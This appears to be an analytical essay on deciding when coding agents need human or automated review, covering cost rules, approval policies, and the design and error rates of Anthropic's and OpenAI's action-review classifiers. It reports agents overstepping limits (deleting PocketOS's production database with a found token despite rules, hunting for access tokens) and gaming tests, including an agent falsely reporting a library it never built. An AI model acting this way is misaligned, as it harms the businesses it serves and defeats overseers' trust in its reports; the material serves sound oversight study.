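For the shipping change, asking a reviewer is worthwhile only if they catch more than 20% of errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

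Even a reviewer that weak would be worth asking about the migration, since *rpL* would be $136. But the average cost after asking would still be about $880, so the review would do little to make the migration safe. Reducing *L* would be far better. If a tested backup cut the loss from a failed migration to $500, acting alone would cost $10 on average, less than the price of asking. One of the main attractions of the approach is that a team can give its agents more freedom by making mistakes cheaper, even if the agents don't improve.

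The rule assumes, among other things, that the reviewer never rejects good work. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) instead counts a reviewer's false alarms as part of the cost of review. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a tenth of the good shipping changes, and each rejection wastes $200 of work, the average cost of asking rises by $19. Asking is still cheaper than acting alone, at $49 against $75, when the reviewer catches 80% of errors. When the reviewer catches 30%, the false alarms make acting alone cheaper.

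The rule also treats *c* and *r* as fixed, but both may depend on the reviewer's workload. Each question takes time the reviewer could have spent on something else, and *Queue & AI* (2026) models how this cost depends on the work waiting in the queue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests pile up. An agent that asks about too many renames could therefore make the reviewer worse at reviewing migrations.

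The rule also simplifies by using averages. A company that would go bankrupt from a single $50,000 loss has good reason to be more cautious than the rule suggests.

Finally, somebody has to estimate *p* and *L*. If a model estimates *p*, its prompt should probably leave out *L*. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, had four AI reviewers estimate the chance that a code change would fail its tests. One version of the prompt set the same penalty for approving a bad change as for rejecting a good one, and the other made the penalty for approving a bad change ten times as large. The penalty should affect whether to approve the change, but not how likely it is to fail. But the estimates moved by about 14 to 17 percentage points on average, and not always in the same direction. For one of the four reviewers, that movement was hard to distinguish from the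 variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

Kudum and colleagues therefore also tried a system in which the model only estimates the risk and ordinary code weighs the two kinds of error. This worked better when both errors counted equally. When approving a faulty change counted ten times as much as asking a person unnecessarily, the rule allowed approval only if the estimated chance of failure was below about 9%, and the system approved nothing. Half of the changes in the test were faulty by design, so the system might do better on a real project. But when mistakes are serious and the estimates are rough, the rule can easily lead the system to ask a person about every change.

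### PostHog's four levels

Few teams will calculate *rpL* for every decision. Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, describes a simpler method from PostHog, a company that makes analytics software. It asks whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether a mistake is cheap to undo, and the answers give four levels:

- *Level 0, assistant* (hard to check, costly to undo). The agent advises or completes lines, and a person does the work.
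- *Level 1, human in the loop* (hard to check, cheap to undo). The agent can produce drafts, and a person judges them.
- *Level 2, delegation* (easy to check, costly to undo). The agent does the work, but there is a final safety check before the change takes effect.
- *Level 3, self-driving* (easy to check, cheap to undo). The agent works without supervision.

One task can contain work at several levels. A PostHog engineer, for example, had to change an assumption that every feature flag indirectly relied on. A feature flag is a switch that turns part of a program on or off for particular users. No simple search could find every place that relied on the assumption, and a mistake would have affected live customers. The engineer did the central part by hand (level 0) and let agents do the less critical work of adding the new logic to PostHog's libraries for other programming languages.

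Another engineer used an agent to rewrite the parser that reads every database query at PostHog. An oracle checked the agent's code, so the engineer hardly read it. The new parser still ran in "shadow mode" for a period, processing real queries without affecting the results, and then replaced the old one in stages. Both precautions limit the loss from a fault, because a fault in shadow mode reaches no customers and a fault early in a staged release reaches only some of them.

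Yoon places most development work at level 2 and only some smaller tasks at level 3. Yoon also argues that the right level depends entirely on the task, not the quality of the model. The expected-cost rule doesn't quite support this, because a better model has a lower *p*, but it shows why the model matters so little when the stakes are high. With the invented figures for the migration, the chance of error would have to fall from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 2,700 before acting alone had a lower expected cost than asking.

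The levels are simple to apply, but how easily a mistake can be undone may depend on a person's review. Yoon counts level 1 work as easy to undo because it stays a draft until a person has verified it. A team that removed this review would also have to reclassify the work.

### A procedure for regulated firms

A bank may have to show its regulator why a person did or didn't review a change, and an engineer's sense that a mistake would be cheap is unlikely to be enough. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* offers such firms a fixed procedure. It describes each task by four features:

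- whether it affects a function that the regulator expects people to oversee, such as approving loans
- how directly it affects customers
- whether the firm can reverse it without harming them
- how sensitive the data is.

A program then assigns the task to one of three tiers. In tier 1, which includes changes to the threshold for granting credit, the agent halts until a person approves the task before coding, and a person must approve again before release. In tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code alone and a person approves the release, for example of a new transfer screen in the bank's app. In tier 3, the agent does everything, and the release is monitored for problems afterwards. A typical tier 3 task is adding a field to an internal log.

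The program applies its rules in a set order. Any task that affects an overseen function goes to tier 1. Of the rest, tasks go to tier 2 if they affect customers directly, or if they affect customers indirectly and either involve personal data or are irreversible. A remaining task goes to tier 1 if the program's description of it is uncertain. Tasks directly connected to an overseen function then go to tier 1, and those with more distant connections go to tier 2. Everything else goes to tier 3.

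As published, this order has some odd results. The program sends a customer-facing task to tier 2 before it checks whether the description is reliable. An internal task with a doubtful description therefore gets more oversight than a customer-facing task with the same problem, although the paper says that greater risk never leads to less oversight. Reversibility also counts only for tasks that affect customers indirectly. If an agent proposed to delete the only copy of internal records with no link to an overseen function, the procedure could put the deletion in tier 3. A firm could fix both problems with small changes to the rules, and should do so before relying on them.

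A wrong description is harder to deal with. If the firm's records list a loan system as an internal tool, with no sign of doubt, the program will treat it as one. The paper acknowledges this weakness.

The paper estimates, from a model rather than a trial, that firms would keep 84 to 97% of the speed of agents working without oversight. The central estimate of 91% assumes that 70% of tasks fall in tier 3 and run at 98% of full speed, 20% fall in tier 2 and run at 85%, and 10% fall in tier 1 and run at 55%. A bank with more work in tier 1 would lose more speed.

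### A deleted production database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

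Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. According to Railway's account, which Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was working on something unrelated when it decided that deleting a storage volume was a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send the command straight to Railway's API, the interface that programs use.

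The token gave the agent access to everything in the account, which was more than its task needed, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project. The agent also used the API, which carried out deletions immediately, while people who deleted the same thing through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel.

PocketOS had a rule against this. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). The rule was right in substance, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. Similarly, in July 2025, an agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025).

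A rule that requires a person's approval for every irreversible action would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if software outside the model had enforced it. Waghmare and Sufi's default policy is such a rule. It also classifies unfamiliar calls as irreversible, so nobody has to predict every dangerous command. The software would have had to cover web requests from the command line, because a gate on Cursor's own tools alone could have missed a request sent directly to Railway.

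The incident is also a reason not to let the agent estimate *L*. Abdelwahab writes that agents often have "no real sense of blast radius" and may not recognize that the volume they are deleting keeps a business running. Abdelwahab was writing for Railway, which has a reputation to protect, but also admits faults in the company's design. If people label deletion of the production database as irreversible in advance, the decision doesn't depend on the agent's estimate.

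Railway recovered the data and changed its API. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that API deletions would now wait 48 hours too. The delay makes deleting the wrong volume much less harmful if somebody notices in time, though an agent is no less likely to do it.

### Mistakes nobody notices

That condition leads to a serious objection to the whole approach. Nobody can undo a mistake they don't know about, so an unnoticed reversible mistake may do as much harm as an irreversible one. If an agent deletes a volume that the company uses only at the end of each month, the 48 hours may pass before anyone looks for it.

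The usual reply is to include the time it takes to notice a mistake when estimating the loss. Suppose an agent's change overcharges 50 customers a day by $2 each. If the shop notices on the first day, it owes $100 in refunds. If it notices after 100 days, it owes $10,000 and has many more annoyed customers. Restoring the old code is equally easy in both cases, so a team that considered only the code would see no difference between them.

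To decide how much autonomy an agent should have, Osmani (2026) asks in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* how cleanly a team can undo the agent's work, how quickly it would find out about a mistake, and what would prove the work right. Even refactoring a payment system may deserve more autonomy than automated documentation, if the payment system has strong tests and the changes can be cleanly undone, while there is nothing reliable to check the documentation against.

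I think this is a good reply, but it still depends on checks. A team can't call a mistake minor until it knows what would reveal it, which for many mistakes will be a test, an alert or a comparison with an oracle. The delay before someone finds a mistake is also hard to estimate in advance, particularly when later work builds on it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a simple model of how errors can compound in this way. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review nothing whenever the average harm from an unreviewed action is less than the cost of a review. If they do spread, the harm per action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In one example, the harm starts at 80% of the cost of a review, and the best policy is to review about 92% of actions. The paper presents this as a conceptual model, not an estimate, but it suggests that judging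 each action separately can understate the harm from autonomy.

### Running the migration

The case for consequences is strongest for decision (f), whether to run the migration on the live database. The agent may have converted a copy of the data without error, but the shop's owner should still decide when to run the script on the live data. PostHog's method puts the migration at level 2 because it is easy to check but hard to undo. The procedure for regulated firms would put it in tier 2 because it directly affects customers.

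The shop can make the decision much less dangerous. The script could write the new prices beside the old ones instead of replacing them, and the shop could stop taking orders until a program has compared every pair. A mistake at that stage could still be undone, because no customer would have paid a wrong price. Restoring the old prices after customers have paid doesn't return anyone's money.

When the agent asks for approval, it should give the owner the results from the test copy, the time of the last backup and the steps for restoring it. The owner can then ask for a fresh backup, or wait until the shop is quiet.

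## The case for a person's approval and the case for a second model's

In the pricing example, the agent needs approval before it runs the migration on the live database. Approval could come from the shop's owner, a programmer acting for the owner, or an automated approver, which is a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer an automated approver with their coding agents, and Anthropic now makes it the default mode for Claude Code in a terminal.

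Supporters of either kind of approval agree that tests and written rules leave some questions open, and that the agent should not have the final say on them. But they tend to have different situations in mind. The case for a person is strongest when there are a few large decisions that someone may have to defend later, and for a second model when an agent makes many small requests during a long session.

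### Who answers for the change

A patch for the Linux kernel must carry a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. By adding it, the person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the line, because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the patch must review all the generated code, make sure it meets the licensing rules and take full responsibility for it. An assistant may find a bug, write a fix and test it, but it must leave the result for the person to review and must never send anything itself.

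The rule goes back to a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable. They also wanted contributors to disclose their use of AI, and the project uses a second line, "Assisted-by", for this.

The disclosure line worked badly. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in an upcoming release carried it, although developers believed AI use was much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. In October 2026, several prominent maintainers supported a proposal to drop the requirement while leaving the submitter's responsibility unchanged. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, objected to restricting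 AI tools at all and argued that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

A sign-off is easier to enforce than an "Assisted-by" line. Anyone can see that a sign-off is missing, but a patch that omits "Assisted-by" looks exactly like one written by hand. The sign-off also gives the maintainers a person to go to with questions, whichever tool wrote the code.

The compiler project LLVM has a policy that lets contributors use any tool but requires them to read and review everything a model generated before they ask anyone else to look at it. The contributor is always the author, is fully accountable and should be able to answer questions during the review. The project encourages newcomers to start with small contributions that they can fully understand.

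LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that the project adopted the policy after nuisance contributions increased during 2025. A patch that takes a few minutes to generate may take a maintainer much longer to assess. Requiring the sender to read it first moves some of that work back to the person who stands to gain from the patch.

The accountability argument doesn't depend on people being especially good at finding mistakes. Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known book on clean code, said in July 2026 that he no longer read his agents' code and relied on tests and other constraints, though he has since changed his approach somewhat. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) first asked how anyone could then know that the code was correct, but quickly conceded that reading code was never foolproof, since some errors get past even careful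 and systematic inspection.

Accountability is a reason to involve a person even if a model would find more mistakes. Someone who signs for a change can explain it, help repair it, and lose colleagues' trust if it was careless. A model that approves a bad change faces no comparable consequence, so the responsibility falls on the people who decided to rely on it.

Requiring a signature doesn't ensure that anyone reads the code, however. A programmer who signs for 50 generated patches a day may accept responsibility for all of them without knowing what most of them do. The rule then settles who is to blame but does little to improve the software. It works as its supporters intend only if the signer has enough time and skill to understand the code.

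### What the repository leaves out

A person may know things that aren't in any file. The shop's owner might know that a large sale starts at midnight, which makes this evening a bad time to run the migration. An agent couldn't learn that from reading the entire repository, nor could a second model from reading the agent's commands.

Files can also be wrong. Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026. Amazon said that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A second model with access to the same wiki could easily have agreed with the advice, but a colleague who knew the page was out of date could have corrected it.

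But the incident complicates the case for a person's approval, because a person was already involved. The engineer had the authority to act on the advice but apparently lacked the knowledge to reject it. Approval from somebody who knew that particular system might have helped.

Several news reports suggested that Amazon had drawn this conclusion. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing such a rule, so the story is weaker evidence than its frequent repetition suggests.

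There is better evidence that Amazon added more general human review. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that the company began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers needed two reviews and written documentation before deploying a change. As reported, the rule applied based on the system's importance, whether or not AI had written the code.

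Amazon itself has confirmed one such measure in its cloud business, AWS. In December 2025, a service that shows customers their cloud costs failed in one region. The Financial Times blamed AI, and according to GeekWire, the story became an example in the debate over who or what is responsible when an agent causes damage. Amazon said a person had set up access permissions incorrectly, a mistake that could have happened with any tool. It still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

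Some questions have no answer until a person chooses one. In decision (d), whether a customer may combine two discount codes, the owner is choosing how to run the shop, not recalling a fact that nobody wrote down. A model that had studied hundreds of other shops might predict the choice quite well, but the owner pays for the discounts and is entitled to a policy that most shops would reject.

A second model doesn't remove the need for this kind of decision, but it may make the agent less likely to ask for one. Anthropic notes that auto mode, which turns on Claude Code's automated approver, encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. The agent still asks when the user's instructions explicitly tell it to, so an owner who wants to decide how discounts combine should say so at the start.

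### Plan, action, change or release

A rule that "a person must approve" is incomplete unless it specifies what the person approves. Four possibilities are common, and each suits a different decision.

| Approval of | What the person examines | A decision it suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | The proposed approach, before any edits | Whether customers may combine codes | A choice that the plan omits or mentions only in passing |
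| An action | One command or tool call | Whether to run the migration on the live database | Mistakes in the code that the command runs |
| A change | The finished code, before the team merges it | Whether the structure can carry later tax rules | Problems that appear only with real data |
| A release | The tested version, before customers get it | Whether to launch before or after the midnight sale | Design faults that do no harm yet |

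The kernel's sign-off and LLVM's policy apply to code changes, while the two reviews reported at Amazon came before deployment. Claude Code also lets users approve plans. In its plan mode, the agent reads the project and writes a proposal, but it normally can't edit the code until the user accepts the proposal. The user can then review every edit or leave the remaining approvals to auto mode.

In manual mode, a person approves or rejects individual actions. That person rarely has much special knowledge that would help in judging a request to list a folder or install a standard package, and there may be hundreds of such requests. A second model is most useful for reviewing these.

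### What tired users do

Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The article describes approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

People could approve 93% of requests without being careless, because most of an agent's requests are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves an even larger share. But a long series of harmless requests may teach people to press "approve" before they have read the next one. The poor results of the paid testers in Anthropic's later experiment are consistent with this.

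People may also decide to stop the prompts altogether. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with OpenAI's Codex. Some users switch to "Full Access", which removes the sandbox and the approvals. Others write very broad exceptions, and a sizeable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command that began with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything its user can, this exception removes much of the sandbox's protection.

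Without a second model, these users would realistically have no reviewer, so an automated approver could make their work much safer even if it missed a fair number of dangerous actions.

Trębacz and colleagues also argue for separating the reviewer from the main agent. The main agent's training rewards it for completing the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. A reviewer that only decides whether an action should run has less reason to favour the task. It is also easier to test, because developers can give it a list of safe and dangerous requests and count its mistakes.

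### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sends only some of the agent's actions to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. In Anthropic's original design, a request goes through these steps:

1. *Tools that can't change anything.* The agent may read files, search the code and update its to-do list without review. The user's own narrow rules also apply at this point, such as one that always allows a code formatter. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, because they would keep the riskiest commands away from the classifier.
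2. *Edits inside the project.* These also go ahead without review, since the team can inspect and undo them through version control.
3. *A quick filter.* The classifier handles everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. In its first stage it gives a one-word answer, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. *A slower second look.* If the first stage flags an action, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
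5. *The outcome.* An approved action runs. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on code or services the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might persuade it with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". Anthropic also hides the output of the agent's tools from the classifier, because a web page or file might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check looks for such instructions in the output and warns the agent about them.

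If the agent asks to delete job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it, because the agent's explanations and tool output have been removed. When Anthropic included the explanations and output, the classifier did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the commands. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

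The user's messages matter because the classifier has to judge consent as well as danger. Deleting a branch of the code may be what the user wanted or a serious overreach. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise one, but "force-push this branch" does.

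Several of the rules came from incidents at Anthropic. In one, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a group of shared computers, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. In another, an agent that had failed to log in began searching the machine for other access tokens. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also used a token it happened to find.

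Consent is harder to trace when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the second agent's session, so every task would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the second agent receives it, and reviews what that agent did before the results go back to the first agent.

### The early error rates

Anthropic published these error rates in early 2026:

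| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked, of 10,000 | Real overreaching actions missed, of 52 | Synthetic data leaks missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 actions. But it also approved some dangerous actions that the first stage would have blocked, so the share of overreaching actions that got through more than doubled.

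The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions. With so small a sample, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be around half the published rate or nearly twice as high. The sampling method adds to the uncertainty, because Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. This missed any overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for the classifier to detect too.

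The ordinary actions came from Anthropic's own employees, whose work may differ from that of people at other companies. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so these rates may not describe the current product.

When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks can be false alarms even if the classifier seldom blocks a harmless action. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so roughly five of every six blocks would be mistakes. If each block ended the session, auto mode would be very frustrating to use. If the agent can try another way instead, a typical false alarm leads to only one more attempt.

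In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user's consent covered the action. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change awaiting review), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier interpreted that approval too broadly. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to correct this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

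This diagnosis gives people who favour human approval a good argument. A second model has to infer from a few messages what the user agreed to, whereas the user can answer the question directly if they read it.

Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn all the prompts off, but says it may be a step backwards for people who carefully examine every action. It describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

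### When the second model hands over to a person

An agent that keeps running into blocks may have misunderstood its task, or the classifier may lack information about the company's systems. Either problem probably needs a person. Auto mode therefore pauses after three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes.

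The user can't change these limits, but Anthropic has changed what happens when an unattended run reaches one. Originally, the run stopped. Now the action is still blocked, but the agent keeps working. This saves more of the unattended work, though the person may learn of the problem much later.

The limits count only the actions that the classifier blocks. If the classifier mistakenly approves a dangerous action, the count doesn't rise and no person is asked. The fallback therefore works well for repeated disagreement between the two models, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that both make.

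### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex has a second model, Auto-review, that decides only on requests to act outside the sandbox and explains each decision. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

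With manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests, which would take four hours to answer at 20 seconds each. The three remaining questions would take a minute at that pace, so the user could spend far more time thinking about each one. The proportions vary with the project and the sandbox settings, but in this snapshot much of the saving comes from the sandbox, which removed 9,280 actions before any model had to judge them.

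OpenAI also found that the reviewer caught 90.3% of the actions it should deny in a synthetic test of overreaching agents, and 99.3% in a synthetic test of attacks through planted instructions. The first figure isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 17% miss rate, because Anthropic's cases came from real sessions.

The two companies disagree about what a reviewer should see. Auto-review receives a shortened record of the session that includes the agent's visible messages and tool output, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, so it could check where the name "abc123" came from, which Anthropic's classifier can't do. But it is also more exposed to misleading text. Anthropic's test supported showing the reviewer less, but it covered only Anthropic's classifier, and there is no direct comparison of the two designs.

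Auto-review ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a denial, but only for one more attempt at exactly the same action. The reviewer checks that attempt too, taking the user's decision into account, and may still refuse if the company's policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

OpenAI's principle for its own use of Codex is that everyday, low-risk actions should go ahead without interruption and riskier ones should stop for review. This is close to the argument for basing review on an action's consequences, with a second model doing most of the reviewing. Trębacz and colleagues don't claim the reviewer catches everything. In their tests, it wrongly approved some commands, and it never sees harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox.

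### Keeping a person for particular actions

A team that uses auto mode can still reserve some actions for a person. Anthropic describes "ask" rules, which always prompt for matching commands, and "deny" rules, which always block them. Both apply before the classifier evaluates the action. The shop could use an ask rule for commands that publish code and let the classifier handle the rest.

Within the classifier, the rules have an order of priority:

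1. Hard blocks apply whatever the user says.
2. Soft blocks cover destructive actions that a user might legitimately want.
3. Exceptions written by the user or the organisation can lift a soft block.
4. A direct and specific request from the user can lift a soft block that remains.

A developer's own exception can override a soft block, so an organisation can't rely on soft blocks for its strictest rules. The classifier will also enforce an instruction from the conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", but the instruction may be lost if the session is summarised. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

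By default, the classifier now blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, and from approving its own. It also blocks production deployments and migrations unless the user has authorised them. So even a product built around a second model gives people a say over changes and releases, at least until a team changes the defaults.

### Safe, authorised and wrong

Auto mode and Auto-review check whether an action is safe and authorised, not whether the code is right. Most of the decisions in the pricing example are ordinary edits inside the project, so neither system reviews them.

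The migration would reach the classifier, which should block it by default. Suppose the owner then writes, "Run the price migration on the live database now." The request is specific and comes from someone entitled to make it, so the classifier can reasonably let the script run. Even if a mistake in the script drops the last digit of every price, the approval would still be correct by the classifier's standard.

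For the same reason, a team estimating the cost of a faulty migration can't use the 83% from auto mode's early results as *r*, the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches. That figure is the classifier's catch rate for dangerous actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Its catch rate could be close to zero for a script that the owner requested and the agent wrote badly.

Judging the code is a separate job, and OpenAI trained a different model for it, which reviews every pull request within the company.

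## Does passing the checks show that the work is right?

Letting an agent make any decision that a check can cover assumes that work which passes the check is usually right. People who would rather decide what to delegate by the consequences, or by whether someone has given approval, tend to doubt this. Two experiments from 2026 bear directly on the disagreement. In one, researchers gave agents a thorough set of tests and examined what the agents built to pass them. In the other, agents worked through long series of requests without learning how they had done.

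### Full marks without the library

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), from Microsoft, describes an experiment in which coding agents had to rebuild a data table, the part of a web page that lets users sort rows, select them and resize columns. The original works with React, a framework for building web pages, and the copy had to work with Angular, a rival framework. The agents were told to produce a library, a set of reusable parts that other programmers could put into their own applications.

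The agents were GitHub's Copilot running Claude Opus 4.7 and Copilot running GPT-5.5. Their scores came from 222 tests, each of which opens a page in a browser and checks one behaviour, such as whether a second click on a column heading reverses the order. The original table passes all 222, so a faithful copy should too. A library does nothing until an application uses it, so the tests run on a small demo application that displays the table.

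Each agent did the task three times under each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

- *No tests.* The agent had to work out for itself how to check its work.
- *Tests with a warning.* The agent could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- *Tests without the warning.* The instructions also dropped some of the advice on how to work.

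| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | Runs where the demo bypassed the library | GPT-5.5: tests passed | Runs where the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. They wrote their own unit tests, but these didn't cover behaviour that depends on a user clicking and dragging. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

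With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The other scored 161, and in that run the agent never ran the tests. But in seven of the 12 runs, some or all of the sorting, selecting, resizing and keyboard navigation was in the demo instead of the library. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.5 wrote a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. It then reported that it had reimplemented the table, including sorting, selection and resizing.

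Reading the code isn't always enough to detect this, because a library can contain a working sorting function that nothing uses. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the library's code for a feature with code that does nothing, and ran the tests again. In one of Claude's runs, this broke 12 of the 29 tests for resizing columns, so the demo was relying on the library. In one of GPT-5.5's runs, all 29 tests still passed, so the behaviour they tested had to come from somewhere else. The same thing happened in all 12 cases where the library had code for a feature and the demo ignored it. In another eight cases, the library had no working code for the feature, so there was nothing to disable.

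The pricing example could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the shop wants one pricing module that its website, invoices and phone app can share, but the tests cover only the checkout page. An agent could put the arithmetic in the checkout page and pass every test. The shop would discover the problem when somebody tried to produce an invoice.

GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in five of its six runs with tests, and Claude in two of six. This is weak evidence of a difference between them, because a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if both agents were equally prone to the problem. The experiment also covers only one task and one product. Ma and colleagues present it as showing that the problem exists and leave open how common it is.

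Giving an agent the tests also gave it a reason to build a demo, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two. None of the six runs without tests produced a demo, so those agents had nowhere except the library to put the behaviour. Other details, however, suggest that the agents neglected whatever the tests didn't measure. When Claude wasn't given the tests, all three of its runs included the file needed to publish the library and ten or eleven test files it had written itself. None of its six runs with the tests included either, even when the library worked.

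The 222 tests were accurate, but they didn't cover the requirement that the code be reusable. Ma and colleagues used a better check to score the runs without tests, connecting each library to a demo they had written themselves. If they had scored every run this way, the unused and missing libraries would presumably have failed. A team that wants a library should therefore test it through an application that the agent didn't write.

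### Twenty requests in a row

The Microsoft agents passed incomplete tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studies the mistakes that remain when an agent has only its own checks. Their benchmark at Amazon, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers actually made. A model wrote the request from the tests the developers had added, and the agent never sees those tests.

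A chain works like this:

1. The agent starts a new conversation with one request and the project as the previous request left it.
2. It edits the code, runs whatever tests it likes and submits the work when it believes the request is complete.
3. A separate program runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent doesn't learn the result.
4. The next request follows, whether or not the work was right.

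Ten models attempted every chain eight times. On average, 51% of attempts ended with a project that passed all the hidden tests, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Only 39% of attempts got through all 20 requests without missing one or breaking something that had worked. Another 12% failed along the way but passed at the end because the agent later happened to repair the failure. The agents complete about 95% of individual requests.

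Most of the difference between 95% and 39% comes from compounding. In chains that had not yet failed, about 4.5% of requests caused the first failure, averaged over the ten models. If that rate is constant, the chance of getting through *n* requests without a failure is 0.955ⁿ.

| Requests | Calculation | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.955^5 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.955^10 | 63% |
| 20 | 0.955^20 | 40% |
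| 50 | 0.955^50 | 10% |

The benchmark stops at 20 requests, so the last row is an extrapolation. The formula fits well up to that point. When Cuadron and Gupta used each model's own failure rate in the formula, its prediction for 20 requests was within three percentage points of the actual result for every model. To have a 90% chance of completing 20 requests cleanly, an agent would need to fail about once in 190 requests instead of once in 22. An agent that is reliable enough for a single request can therefore still be a poor choice for a week of unsupervised work.

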